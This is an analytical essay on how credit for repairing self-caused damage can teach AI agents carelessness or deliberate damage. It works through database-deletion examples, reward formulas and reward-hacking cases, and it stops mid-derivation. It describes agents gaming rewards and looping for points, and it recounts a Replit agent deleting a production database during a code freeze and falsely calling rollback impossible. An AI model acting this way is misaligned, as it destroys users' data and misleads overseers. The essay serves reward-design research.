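# The perverse incentive in rewarding AI agents for cleaning up damage they caused

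## How agents are trained and scored, and what credit for cleanup means

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a database client, a web browser or a command line, that let it change things outside the conversation. Agents make mistakes with these tools, and some then repair the damage. Rewarding the repair may create a perverse incentive, which is a reward that increases the problem it was meant to reduce. If repair is easy, an agent may do less to avoid mistakes. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) compares this possibility to moral hazard, the economists' term for the extra risks people take when something shields them from the consequences. Rewarding corrections may also teach a model to make errors so that it can correct them. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) reports this exploit from its own codebase.

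Developers still want agents that recover from their mistakes. No agent avoids every mistake, and one that stops after a mistake, or continues as if nothing had happened, leaves the user with the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats recovery as a research goal in its own right. Current agents are bad at it. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), the best of the 12 models tested completed only 16% of its recoveries unaided. Training can help. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a trained model corrected 41.4% of failed tool calls in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained version facing the same failures. A scoring rule that removed every reason to repair damage would undo that improvement.

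### One task, two routes

Suppose a company asks an agent to delete a table of test accounts from its customer database. On the careful route, the agent lists the tables, checks which one holds the test accounts, takes a fresh backup and deletes that table. On the careless route, it guesses from the table names and deletes the table of real customers. It then notices the mistake, restores that table from last night's backup and deletes the test table.

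Agents have already caused this kind of damage to live systems. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases, including one at Replit and one at DataTalks.Club. In July 2025, during a declared code freeze, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback worked. In February 2026, a coding agent at DataTalks.Club destroyed a production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally.

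An *unsafe step* is a single action that causes damage, or risks it without authority or reasonable precaution, whatever happens later. Deleting the customer table is an unsafe step. Deleting the right table would also be unsafe if the agent had guessed which one it was and had no backup. *Cleanup* means later actions by the same agent that repair, reverse or compensate for damage from its own unsafe step. The agent's restore from last night's backup counts as cleanup, but Amazon's rescue of DataTalks.Club does not, because the agent didn't carry it out.

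If customers changed their addresses this morning, those changes are still missing after the restore. This loss is *residual harm*, which is the harm that remains after cleanup compared with what would have happened without the unsafe step. We assume for now that nobody has changed the database since the backup, so both routes end with exactly the same tables.

### How reward changes behaviour

A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt at a task: every state, action and tool result. A state is the situation at a given moment, here the contents of the database and the conversation so far. An action is a message or a tool call. A *reward* is a number that a scoring program assigns to a single action or to the whole attempt. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make behaviour that led to high reward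 more likely. This works even if the model has no information about the scoring rule and no goal of getting reward.

A raw reward means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, gets its comparison from several attempts at the same task. *TAPO* (2026) calls it the de facto training algorithm for agents that search and compute with tools. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question; Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, who trained customer-service agents, sampled four conversations per task. GRPO turns the reward R of each attempt into an advantage A:

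A = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update makes an attempt's actions more probable if the attempt scores above the group mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it scores below (a negative advantage).

Suppose the agent attempts the database task four times, with a reward of 1 if the final database is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first attempt follows the careful route and scores 1. The second deletes the customer table, restores it, finishes the job and also scores 1. The third deletes the table and fails to restore it correctly, and the fourth gives up without changing anything, so both score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

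Basic GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every action in that attempt, a limitation that *ProAS* (2026) calls the dilemma of uniform credit assignment. In the attempt with the successful restore, the wrong deletion therefore gets the same +1 as the restore. The same deletion gets a negative advantage in the attempt with the botched restore, so the two roughly cancel across the group. The successful restore occurs only in an attempt that scored well, so its net credit is positive.

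Now suppose the agent has become good at restoring, and all four attempts end with the right database, two by the careful route and two by the careless one. Every reward is 1, so every advantage is zero. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a group with identical rewards yields no learning signal. This group therefore doesn't push the agent towards the careless route or away from it.

### Final state, whole trajectory, single action

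*Outcome-only scoring* judges a trajectory by its final state alone. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customers of a shop and an airline, lets the agent change records through tools, and compares the final database with the one correct result. It also checks that the agent's replies contain the required information. The method is fast and needs no human judge. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can break the rules and still get a full score, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed. τ-bench supports checks on individual actions, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), most tasks leave them out of the main reward.

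*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses a similar comparison for its 507 business tasks. Its evaluator rejects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects only if they remain at the end. On either benchmark, an agent that wrongly deleted something and then restored it exactly would score the same as one that never deleted it.

Developers use such scores for training as well as testing. Modecrua and colleagues trained an agent on τ-bench's airline tasks, with an outcome reward of 1 if the final database matched the target and 0 otherwise. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes training a model to imitate example trajectories, keeping only those that reached the target state. Such a filter keeps trajectories in which the agent made a mistake and then repaired it.

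A scorer can instead read the whole trajectory and return one verdict. In *AgentDoG* (2026), the judge marks a trajectory unsafe if it contains any unsafe action. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies the same rule but counts only actions the agent executed, not those it only proposed or that a safeguard blocked. Under this rule, the careless route is unsafe however well the restore goes. Deleting the customer table and leaving it deleted gets the same verdict, so restoring the table earns the agent no credit.

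Other scorers judge actions one at a time. CRATE-S, a method for phone agents in *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026), gives each step a risk label of 0 or 1 and combines the evidence without relying on the final screen.

How much the choice matters depends on the tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user authorized. The scorer checks every change the agent made against that list, and separately checks whether the final state meets the goal. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorized change. Much of that comes from deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask first and any change counts as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%. A change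 stays in the record even if the agent later reverses it, so this kind of scorer would pass the careless database run on its goal and fail it on authorization.

Even when each action is scored separately, a mistake can get credit for its later repair in training. Later rewards usually count towards earlier actions too, because an early action may have made a later success possible. In the version of GRPO with step rewards that *DeepSeekMath* describes, an action's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards from that point on. Modecrua and colleagues discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn. With that discount, if the scorer gives −1 for a wrong deletion and +1 for a restore three turns later, the deletion's total is −1 + 0.9³, or about −0.27, before normalization. Without discounting, the total is zero.

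Rewards for single actions are also easy to get wrong. Modecrua and colleagues' larger model passed 54% of test tasks when trained with their first set of these rewards and 68% when trained on the final outcome alone, though they attribute 70% of that gap to a different learning rate. After they recalibrated the rewards, the model reached 69.5%. This small gain over outcome-only training took a good deal of work, which probably helps explain why outcome-only rewards remain attractive.

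### Where credit for cleanup comes from

*Recovery credit* is any reward or score that an agent receives for cleanup, including the removal of a penalty it would otherwise bear. The most visible form is an explicit bonus. SCoRe, the method in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has a model answer a problem twice and adds a term to the reward for the second answer:

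bonus = α × (reward of second answer − reward of first answer)

The constant α is ideally above 1. Without the bonus, training could settle on a model that answers directly and never learns to correct itself. With α at 1.5, turning a wrong answer into a right one earns 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 on the second attempt, while an answer that is right both times earns 1 on each attempt, or 2 in all. Changing a right answer to a wrong one brings a penalty of 1.5.

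*COBALT* (2026) trains models to write programs over several attempts. It uses a much smaller bonus, equal to 0.1 times the increase in the share of tests passed compared with the best earlier program. In both methods, the flawed first attempt is only a draft and harms nobody. A developer could add the same kind of bonus for the database agent, such as an extra 0.5 for restoring a deleted table.

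Credit can also mean removing a penalty. A *standing-damage penalty* lowers the score for damage still present at the end, so the agent can avoid it by cleaning up. A *step penalty* lowers the score once, when the agent takes an unsafe step, and is never reversed.

Kaya and colleagues measure the damage that remains after recovery. They ran agents on nine database systems and counted protected rows as lost only if a recovery drill failed to restore them. Apache Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and these snapshots undid every such loss, so none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss. The measure suits a comparison of databases, and agents got no credit for the recovery because the researchers' own harness ran the drill. But if a developer used this measure as an agent's safety score, an agent that emptied a Cassandra table and then restored it would get full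 marks.

Outcome-only scoring gives credit for recovery even though it has no term for repair. Once the agent has deleted the customer table, it scores 0 if it stops there and 1 if it restores the table and finishes the task, and the difference is the recovery credit. The table below compares the forms, using arbitrary sizes of 1 for the reward for a correct final database, 0.5 for the bonus and 1 for each penalty.

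| Scoring rule | Careful route | Deletes wrong table, restores it | Deletes wrong table, leaves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final state only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final state plus bonus for the restore | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Final state minus standing-damage penalty | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Final state minus step penalty | 1 | 0 | −1 |

In every row, restoring the customer table once it is gone raises the score. The careless route scores lower than the careful one only with the step penalty, and it scores higher with the bonus.

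## The argument that credit for cleanup teaches carelessness, premise by premise

Those scores leave out the extra steps the careful agent takes to check the tables and make a backup. They also leave out the fact that the careless agent will often guess right and do no damage. Once the comparison includes both, an agent may do better by skipping precautions even under a score that adds no bonus for repairs.

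The concern about cleanup has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the agent stops taking precautions because accidents it repairs reduce its reward little or not at all. The database agent, for example, would guess from table names more often. In the strong form, the agent causes damage in order to earn credit for the repair, so the database agent would delete the customer table just to restore it.

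Five premises lead to the weak claim:

1. Taking care costs the agent time or reward.
2. Damage that the agent repairs lowers its score little or not at all, or even raises it.
3. The agent can cause the damage itself.
4. Its cleanup succeeds often enough.
5. Training responds to the resulting difference in reward.

The strong claim doesn't require the premise that care takes effort, because an agent that gains overall from causing and repairing damage has a reason to cause it even if care is effortless. But it does require a more generous scoring rule, under which the credit for a repair exceeds everything the agent loses through the accident and the repair.

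### When carelessness pays

Let k be the cost of care, in points of reward, and let p be the added chance of damage when the agent is careless. If damage occurs, the agent pays a step penalty D and spends m on cleanup. With probability s the cleanup succeeds and earns a bonus C. Otherwise the damage is still there at the end, and the agent bears the standing-damage penalty U, which here includes any task reward it loses. On average, one accident therefore costs the agent

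D + m − sC + (1 − s)U

Skipping care saves k every time and brings on an extra accident with probability p. Carelessness pays when

p[D + m − sC + (1 − s)U] < k

Accidents that happen even to a careful agent appear on both sides and cancel out.

Suppose k = 2, p = 0.1, m = 1, s = 0.9 and U = 20 (invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic). With a bonus of 5 and no step penalty, the agent gains an average of 4.5 − 1 − 2 = 1.5 points each time it deletes the wrong table and tries to restore it, even if it deletes the table deliberately.

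Without the bonus, an accident loses the agent 1 + 2 = 3 points. Deliberate damage also loses 3 points, which defeats the strong claim. The weak claim still stands, because carelessness loses only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points on average and saves 2. To make care the better choice, the developer needs a step penalty D such that 0.1 × (D + 3) is more than 2, so D must be above 17. If the bonus of 5 stays in place, D must be above 21.5.

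The penalty has to be this large because the formula applies D only when damage occurs, which is in one careless attempt in ten. But guessing without a backup is unsafe even when nothing is damaged. A scorer that could detect the missing backup would apply D to every careless attempt. The condition would then become D + p[m − sC + (1 − s)U] < k, and any D above 1.7 would be enough. However, an omitted precaution is much harder to detect than a deleted table.

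### Whether care costs anything

Extra checks may well carry no penalty. Under outcome-only scoring, a run with ten careful queries earns the same reward as a run with none if the outcome is the same, and training sometimes makes runs longer. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's tool-call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training on outcome rewards. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), reinforcement learning made an agent better at reading back its own writes to confirm them. If k is zero and an accident lowers the reward by any amount, being careful earns more and the weak claim fails.

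Neither result is quite about precaution, though. Additional tool calls are not necessarily additional checks. Reading back a write catches a mistake only after it has happened, so this habit may help more with cleanup than with prevention.

Many developers also penalize each step, because long runs are expensive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) lists tool-call budgets and penalties on unnecessary searches among the methods in use. Discounting has a similar effect. Modecrua and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, so an extra check that delays the final reward by one turn reduces the credit earlier actions receive from it by a tenth. Cleanup also takes turns, but only after an accident, whereas checking takes turns in every attempt.

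Sometimes an agent can act safely only by giving up the task. *AURA-Eval* (2026) cut off recorded agent runs at a safety-critical decision and asked 20 models what they would do next. Frontier models chose an unsafe action in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and in 27–40% when there was none. The cases with no safe way to fulfil the request may also be harder in other respects, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is what we would expect if models took fewer precautions when those precautions interfered more with the task.

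The premise therefore holds in only some training set-ups. A developer can estimate k directly by comparing the average rewards of careful and careless runs in which nothing went wrong.

### Whether repaired damage goes unpunished

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) bases its outcome label on whether a reasonable user, looking at the end state, would consider the task done, so a correctly restored database passes. Some ways of assigning credit would even reward the mistake itself. In *FC-SWE*, Liufu, Hu and colleagues (2026) train coding agents that get a second attempt when their first patch fails its tests. They point out that if a trainer gave both attempts the final result, rewards of 0 and 1 would become 1 and 1, and the failed patch would earn full reward.

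Other rewards apply only in dangerous situations. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a reward term that is high when an agent in a high-risk state acts as a separate recovery policy would, and that has no effect in low-risk states. The term rewards steering away from harm rather than repairing it, but an agent must get into danger to collect it.

A score can also miss damage altogether. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains agents that keep educational records. The untrained agent passed a check on the content of its work in 93.9% of 180 trials, but passed a check on the resulting state of the workspace in only 51.1%. An agent trained on the content check alone would lose nothing by corrupting a record, and would have no reason to spend effort repairing it.

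A developer who knows all this can use a better score. Liufu and colleagues give each attempt its own test result. The safety judge in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* already disregards later repairs. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) penalizes violations anywhere in the history of a run, so an agent that publishes a report based on outdated evidence is still penalized if it then renews the evidence.

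This objection is correct. The argument applies only to scores that overlook repaired damage, and nobody has to use one. But two of these remedies have limits. A safety verdict changes what an agent learns only if it enters the training reward or decides which examples the trainer keeps. Giving each attempt its own result works in *FC-SWE* because the trainer resets the code between attempts. The database agent deletes and restores the table within a single attempt, so one result would still cover both actions.

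### Whether the agent causes the damage

Developers can test or train recovery without letting the agent cause the damage. Li and colleagues define recovery as a route from a harmful state to a safe one, and they score that route regardless of how the harm arose. Dokme and colleagues resume agents from saved states just after an error, usually one made by another model. If a developer built training tasks this way, every attempt would begin with the same damage, so the agent could not raise its score by causing it.

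That removes the most obvious opportunity for the exploit. But the agent can still use its tools to do new damage after the start, and a bonus for every repair would reward it for causing that damage and then fixing it. Practice at recovery also raises s, so accidents reduce the agent's reward less in any other training where it starts with an intact database.

Outside such set-ups the premise is hard to dispute, because the same command can delete a test table or a customer table. A developer can block some of these actions with permissions, but an agent that has to change records as part of its job can also change the wrong ones.

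### Why the incentive grows with recovery skill

If an agent's cleanup usually fails, accidents lose it a lot of reward, so it does better by being careful. The table shows how the example changes with s when every other number stays the same. There is no step penalty except in the column that shows how large one would have to be.

| Chance that cleanup succeeds (s) | Cost of one accident, no bonus | Average gain from carelessness, no bonus | Step penalty above which care wins, no bonus | Cost of one accident, bonus of 5 |
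| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 | 17.8 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.7 | 17 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 19 | −4 |

Deliberate damage benefits the agent only when there is a bonus and s is above 0.84. Carelessness benefits it at every level of s in the table, but at 0.16 the gain is so small that minor changes reverse it. If p were 0.12 instead of 0.1, being careful would be better at that level, but an agent with s at 0.9 would still do much better by being careless.

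Each rise in s reduces the agent's loss from an accident in proportion to C + U, the recovery credit. The agent gains by attempting a repair only if s(C + U) is greater than m. The recovery credit therefore creates both the incentive to repair and the incentive to be careless.

This is why a larger standing-damage penalty does little to restrain a skilled agent. With s at 0.9 and no bonus or step penalty, U would have to exceed 190 for care to score higher than carelessness. With s at 1, no value of U would be enough, because the agent never incurs the penalty. Penalizing the cleanup doesn't work well either. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes unnecessary recovery in its robot-training reward, which discourages needless resets. But if the database agent lost more than 18 points for a restore, it would score higher by leaving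 the customer table deleted.

The obvious objection is that current agents repair badly. The lowest level in the table matches the best unaided result in Dokme and colleagues' tests, where 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix. But averages hide large differences between models. Given repair guidance on 18 fixable telecom and banking errors, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 13 and Llama-3.3-70B from none. Gupta (2026) found a similar divide in *AgentFaultBench* after injecting tool errors into agents' work. Two stronger models already completed the recoverable cases, while GPT-4o mini still benefited from a revised recovery policy.

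Agents also recover more often from types of error they have recovered from before. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% when the later error was of the same type. A careless habit tends to produce the same type of error repeatedly, so the relevant s may be higher than an agent's average.

Training raises s as well, even when it contains no recovery attempts. Liufu and colleagues measured how often a model that failed its first attempt at a patch succeeded on its second. The rate was 11.6% before training, 15.7% after ordinary GRPO on single attempts, and 19.0% after training on recovery attempts. These agents started again from clean code, so the figures measure learning from a failure more than undoing damage. However, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*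 reports gains in tool-call correction, which supports the same conclusion. A step penalty set early in training may therefore be too small later. In the example, a penalty of 5 keeps the agent careful when s is 0.16 but not once s reaches 0.5.

The incentive depends on whether the scorer counts the damage as repaired. In AppWorld, one of the environments Dokme and colleagues used, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, and some of those 40 still contained a duplicate payment. If an agent were trained on that test, its effective s would be higher than its real skill at repair.

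Greater capability can also change the other terms. An agent that checks faster has a lower k, which favours care. An agent that guesses better has a lower p, which gives it more reason to be careless but also means fewer accidents. We can't tell from the formula which of these changes will be largest, so the prediction that capable agents have more reason to be careless assumes that k doesn't fall too far.

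### Whether training picks up the difference

A difference in average reward matters only if training on it changes behaviour. Shen tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, on tasks where breaking a stated rule earned more reward than any strategy that obeyed it. In one task, the agent had to complete computing jobs and could send only a limited number of requests to an outside service. Requests beyond the limit still worked and let the agent finish more jobs. Before training, 12.5% of attempts broke the limit and earned more than any attempt within it could have. After training on the task reward alone, 70.8% did, although the instructions stated the limit every time. In a longer run, the rate reached 97.9%, even though only a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict between the rule and the reward.

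Shen then subtracted 1 from the reward of any run with a violation. Profitable violations fell to zero, but care reduced the amount of work done under the limit to 0.689, compared with 0.908 for the model that had learned to ignore the limit. According to Shen, the penalty must exceed the reward gap between the best violating strategy and the best compliant one. A penalty on every careless attempt must meet a condition of the same form. These tasks support the premise about training, but they involve no cleanup, so they don't test the rest of the argument.

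But reinforcement learning can't reinforce behavior the agent never tries. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes only another tool works. A training run had a 50% chance of learning to switch tools when about 35 of its groups of attempts were expected to include a win by switching. When switching made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the games the models first learned from, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

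This is a bigger problem for the strong claim than for the weak one. Agents already skip checks, so training has plenty of examples to reinforce. Deleting a table just to restore it must be very rare in an untrained agent. If it happened in one attempt in 10,000, a run would need about 87,500 groups of four attempts to reach 35 expected successes. That threshold is specific to those puzzles, so this is only a rough guide. More training can make up for rarity. With four to eight times as much, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before.

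The behavior in the strong claim could also start more easily, through ordinary accidents. With the bonus of 5, a careless run with a repaired accident scores 4 points more than a careless run without one. GRPO then makes every action in the accident run more probable, including the wrong deletion. Over many updates, this could produce an agent that regularly deletes the wrong table, even if it never set out to do so as a scheme. This is a prediction from theory, though *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* reports a related exploit with flawed first answers.

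Models do collect bonuses of this general kind. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model earned points for certain behaviour without getting more answers right. The proposed fix is to award those points only when the answer is correct. This would not help with the database, because the final state after a successful restore is correct and the model would still receive the bonus.

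Training may also respond less to rare penalties than the formula implies. Suppose that care prevents all damage and there is no bonus. Of every 100 careless attempts, 90 do no damage and score 2 points more than a careful attempt, nine end in a successful repair and score 1 point more, and one leaves the damage in place and scores 19 points less. Most small groups will contain no such failure. When one does, GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of eight the failed attempt's advantage can't fall below about −2.6, however large the penalty. The threshold of 17 for D is right for an agent that maximizes its average reward, but a model trained with GRPO may not behave like one.

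Other effects of GRPO work against the argument. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models retry more often in runs that end in a wrong answer. The negative advantage for those runs also penalizes the retries that worked, so training on outcomes can discourage recovery as well as reward it. And if all the attempts in a group end with the right database and steps carry no penalty, outcome-only scoring doesn't encourage carelessness. A step penalty would create a difference in scores within that group, and *RLVP* (2026) recommends penalties on the path for this reason.

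### Why no intent is needed

Neither claim requires intent, foresight or malice, although the phrase "in order to earn credit" makes the strong claim sound like a plan. The phrase means that the credit explains why the behaviour became common. Training can remove the habit of taking backups even from an agent that has no wish to harm anyone.

*Recovery RL* (2020) describes an early example in much simpler systems. One policy proposes actions to complete a task, and a second policy takes over whenever a proposal looks too risky. The task policy learns only from what happens after the takeover, so it may keep proposing the same unsafe actions, even though it cannot plan to exploit the second policy.

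Some exploits may nevertheless depend on an ability to predict the scorer. In a coding environment studied in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appeared only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept. An agent can skip a backup without this ability, but it might need it to cause damage deliberately, at least if it has few accidents to learn from. An agent that could work out how much reward a repair would earn would probably find the exploit much sooner.

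Carelessness could increase without any change to the agent's training. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* describes a moral hazard that mainly concerns developers. Users tire of confirming every action, so a developer with an easy and reliable rollback may let the agent act when it is less sure of what the user wants, which would lead to more mistakes. The paper presents this as an untested hypothesis.

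## The comparison with reward hacking: being paid for work one has created

The strong claim dates from at least 1995, when AI researchers were already warning that an agent rewarded for cleaning up may make a mess first. Researchers now class this as *reward hacking*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses the term for an easy solution that formally maximizes the reward but goes against the designer's intent. The comparison fits an agent that deletes a table to restore it, but it fits much less well when an agent merely stops making backups. A well-known mathematical remedy for loops that earn reward does not change the incentives of an agent that stops making backups.

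### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward T, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy P, which is the reward the agent actually gets. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and P(π) and T(π) are the average totals that a policy π earns on the two measures. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

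P(π′) > P(π) but T(π′) < T(π)

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a robot that cleans a house whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. A reward for the attic only is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A reward for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the score while making the owner worse off. Small changes in what the owner wants can also matter. An equal reward for every room is not hackable if the attic is worth 1 to the owner, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. The same reward becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot scores higher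 for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning the kitchen, which is worth more to the owner than the other two combined.

The database agent's bonus for restoring a table fails this test because the careless approach scores higher, even though the developer prefers the careful one.

Outcome-only scoring can also favour the worse agent. This is less obvious because a careful run and a repaired accident both score 1, but agents' average scores can differ over many tasks. Suppose the developer values a careful run at 1, an unfinished task at 0, and a repaired accident at 0.8 because customers couldn't log in while their table was missing. An agent that is always careful but gives up on one task in 100 averages 0.99 on both the outcome score and the developer's valuation. An agent that always deletes the wrong table and restores it averages 1 on the outcome score, which is higher, but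 only 0.8 on the developer's valuation.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are almost unavoidable when the agent can mix its actions at random in any proportions. A proxy then avoids them only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Reversals are easier to avoid when the agent has only a finite list of policies to choose from.

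This makes "hackable" a weak criticism, because it applies to nearly every score a developer could write down. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative. Even if a bad pair of policies exists, training may not move from one to the other. A loop that the agent can repeat for more reward is a more specific danger, and there are real examples.

### From the vacuum cleaner to the racing boat

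Russell and Norvig (1995) describe the problem in a footnote to *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. If a vacuum-cleaning agent is judged by how much dirt it cleans up, some clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. Russell and Norvig would rather measure how clean the floor is, though they admit this is harder than weighing the dirt.

Their remedy resembles outcome-only scoring if the inspection comes at the end of the shift. An agent then earns nothing by bringing in dirt, but it also loses nothing if it carelessly spills dirt and removes it before the inspection. Slides from the University of Washington (2022) raise another possible remedy, a large penalty for dumping dirt, which would be a step penalty.

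Amodei and colleagues made a similar point in 2016 with a fictional office robot. The robot may create work for itself if it is rewarded for cleaning messes, or close its eyes if it is rewarded for not seeing any. A developer who scores repairs has to worry about both problems. Rewarding the agent for each restored table gives it a reason to delete tables, and penalizing only the damage the scorer can see gives it a reason to hide deletions.

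These robots were thought experiments, but a real learning agent had already found a loop of this kind. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

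OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, timing its turns to hit them as soon as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

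More recent systems behave similarly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI, most of them reported first-hand by the researchers involved. One account concerns a 2019 benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the units' shields. Some units regrow their shields, so the agents avoided killing those units, let the shields recover and damaged them again.

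Dharna and colleagues conclude that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, haven't ended reward hacking and can make it worse. They describe a 2024 experiment with the dungeon game NetHack, in which an agent received extra reward based on a language model's judgment of its progress. The agent was supposed to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters look like other creatures. Eventually a monster looked like the Oracle, and the game's success check counted this as finding the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit, and the researchers suspected that the extra reward had made their agent a better explorer.

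That matters for the strong claim, because an agent that explores better is more likely to delete and restore a table at least once while a bonus is on offer. But the bicycle, boat and StarCraft examples come from simulators where a short loop is easy to enter by chance and easy to repeat. They show that learning agents exploit loops that earn reward, but not how often a language-model agent with a database would find one by chance.

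### What the cases have in common

In each of these loops, the agent loses little or no reward by leaving a state and gains reward by returning to it. The table lists the steps, with the database agent's hypothetical bonus for comparison.

| Case | Step out | Cost of the step out | Step back | What the step back earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office robot (thought experiment, 2016) | Makes a mess | None | Cleans it up | Reward for each mess cleaned |
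| Bicycle (1998) | Rides away from the goal | None | Rides towards the goal | Reward for progress |
| Racing boat (2016) | Circles until the targets return | None | Hits the targets again | Points |
| StarCraft agents (2019) | Let enemy shields regrow | None | Damage the shields again | Reward for damage |
| Database agent with a bonus | Deletes the customer table | None | Restores it | Bonus for the repair |

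The boat and the StarCraft agents can repeat their work more easily than the others because the game resets it for them. The database agent has to undo the good state itself, as the bicycle did by riding away. It also has to spend effort on the restore and risk a failure, so repeating the loop is worthwhile only if the bonus outweighs the effort and the risk.

Klassen (2016) gives a small numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent moves along a short track, losing 1 point for every move and gaining 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A forward move now gains 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so each step forward and back gains 1 point. An agent with unlimited time would therefore score more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

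With a time limit, the best plan is to go back and forth until there is just enough time left to finish, and then finish. The database agent could do the same. If it earns 1 for the right final database and 0.5 for every restore, it can score 3 instead of 1 by deleting and restoring the customer table four times before completing its task. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, but checking the final database wouldn't reveal the repeated deletions.

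Amodei and colleagues mention capping the total reward as one simple defence against reward hacking. Rewarding at most one restore per task would lower the score in this example to 1.5. This would stop the agent from repeating the loop, but the agent would still gain from going through it once.

### A reward that takes the profit out of round trips

Klassen's 3 extra points are a *shaping reward*, which is a reward along the way that a designer adds because a single reward at the end gives a learner too little guidance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

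γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor for each step of delay. With γ = 1, this is just the rise in potential. On Klassen's track, the potential rises by 3 at each position. A forward move still gains 2 points, but a backward move now costs 4, so going forward and back loses 2. That is exactly what two moves cost before the designer added anything.

We can apply the same rule to the database. Let s be the intact database and d the database without its customer table, and suppose that deleting and restoring take one step each. The deletion earns

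γΦ(d) − Φ(s)

The restore comes one step later, so γ multiplies its reward:

γ[γΦ(s) − Φ(d)] = γ²Φ(s) − γΦ(d)

In the sum of the two, γΦ(d) cancels:

(γ² − 1)Φ(s)

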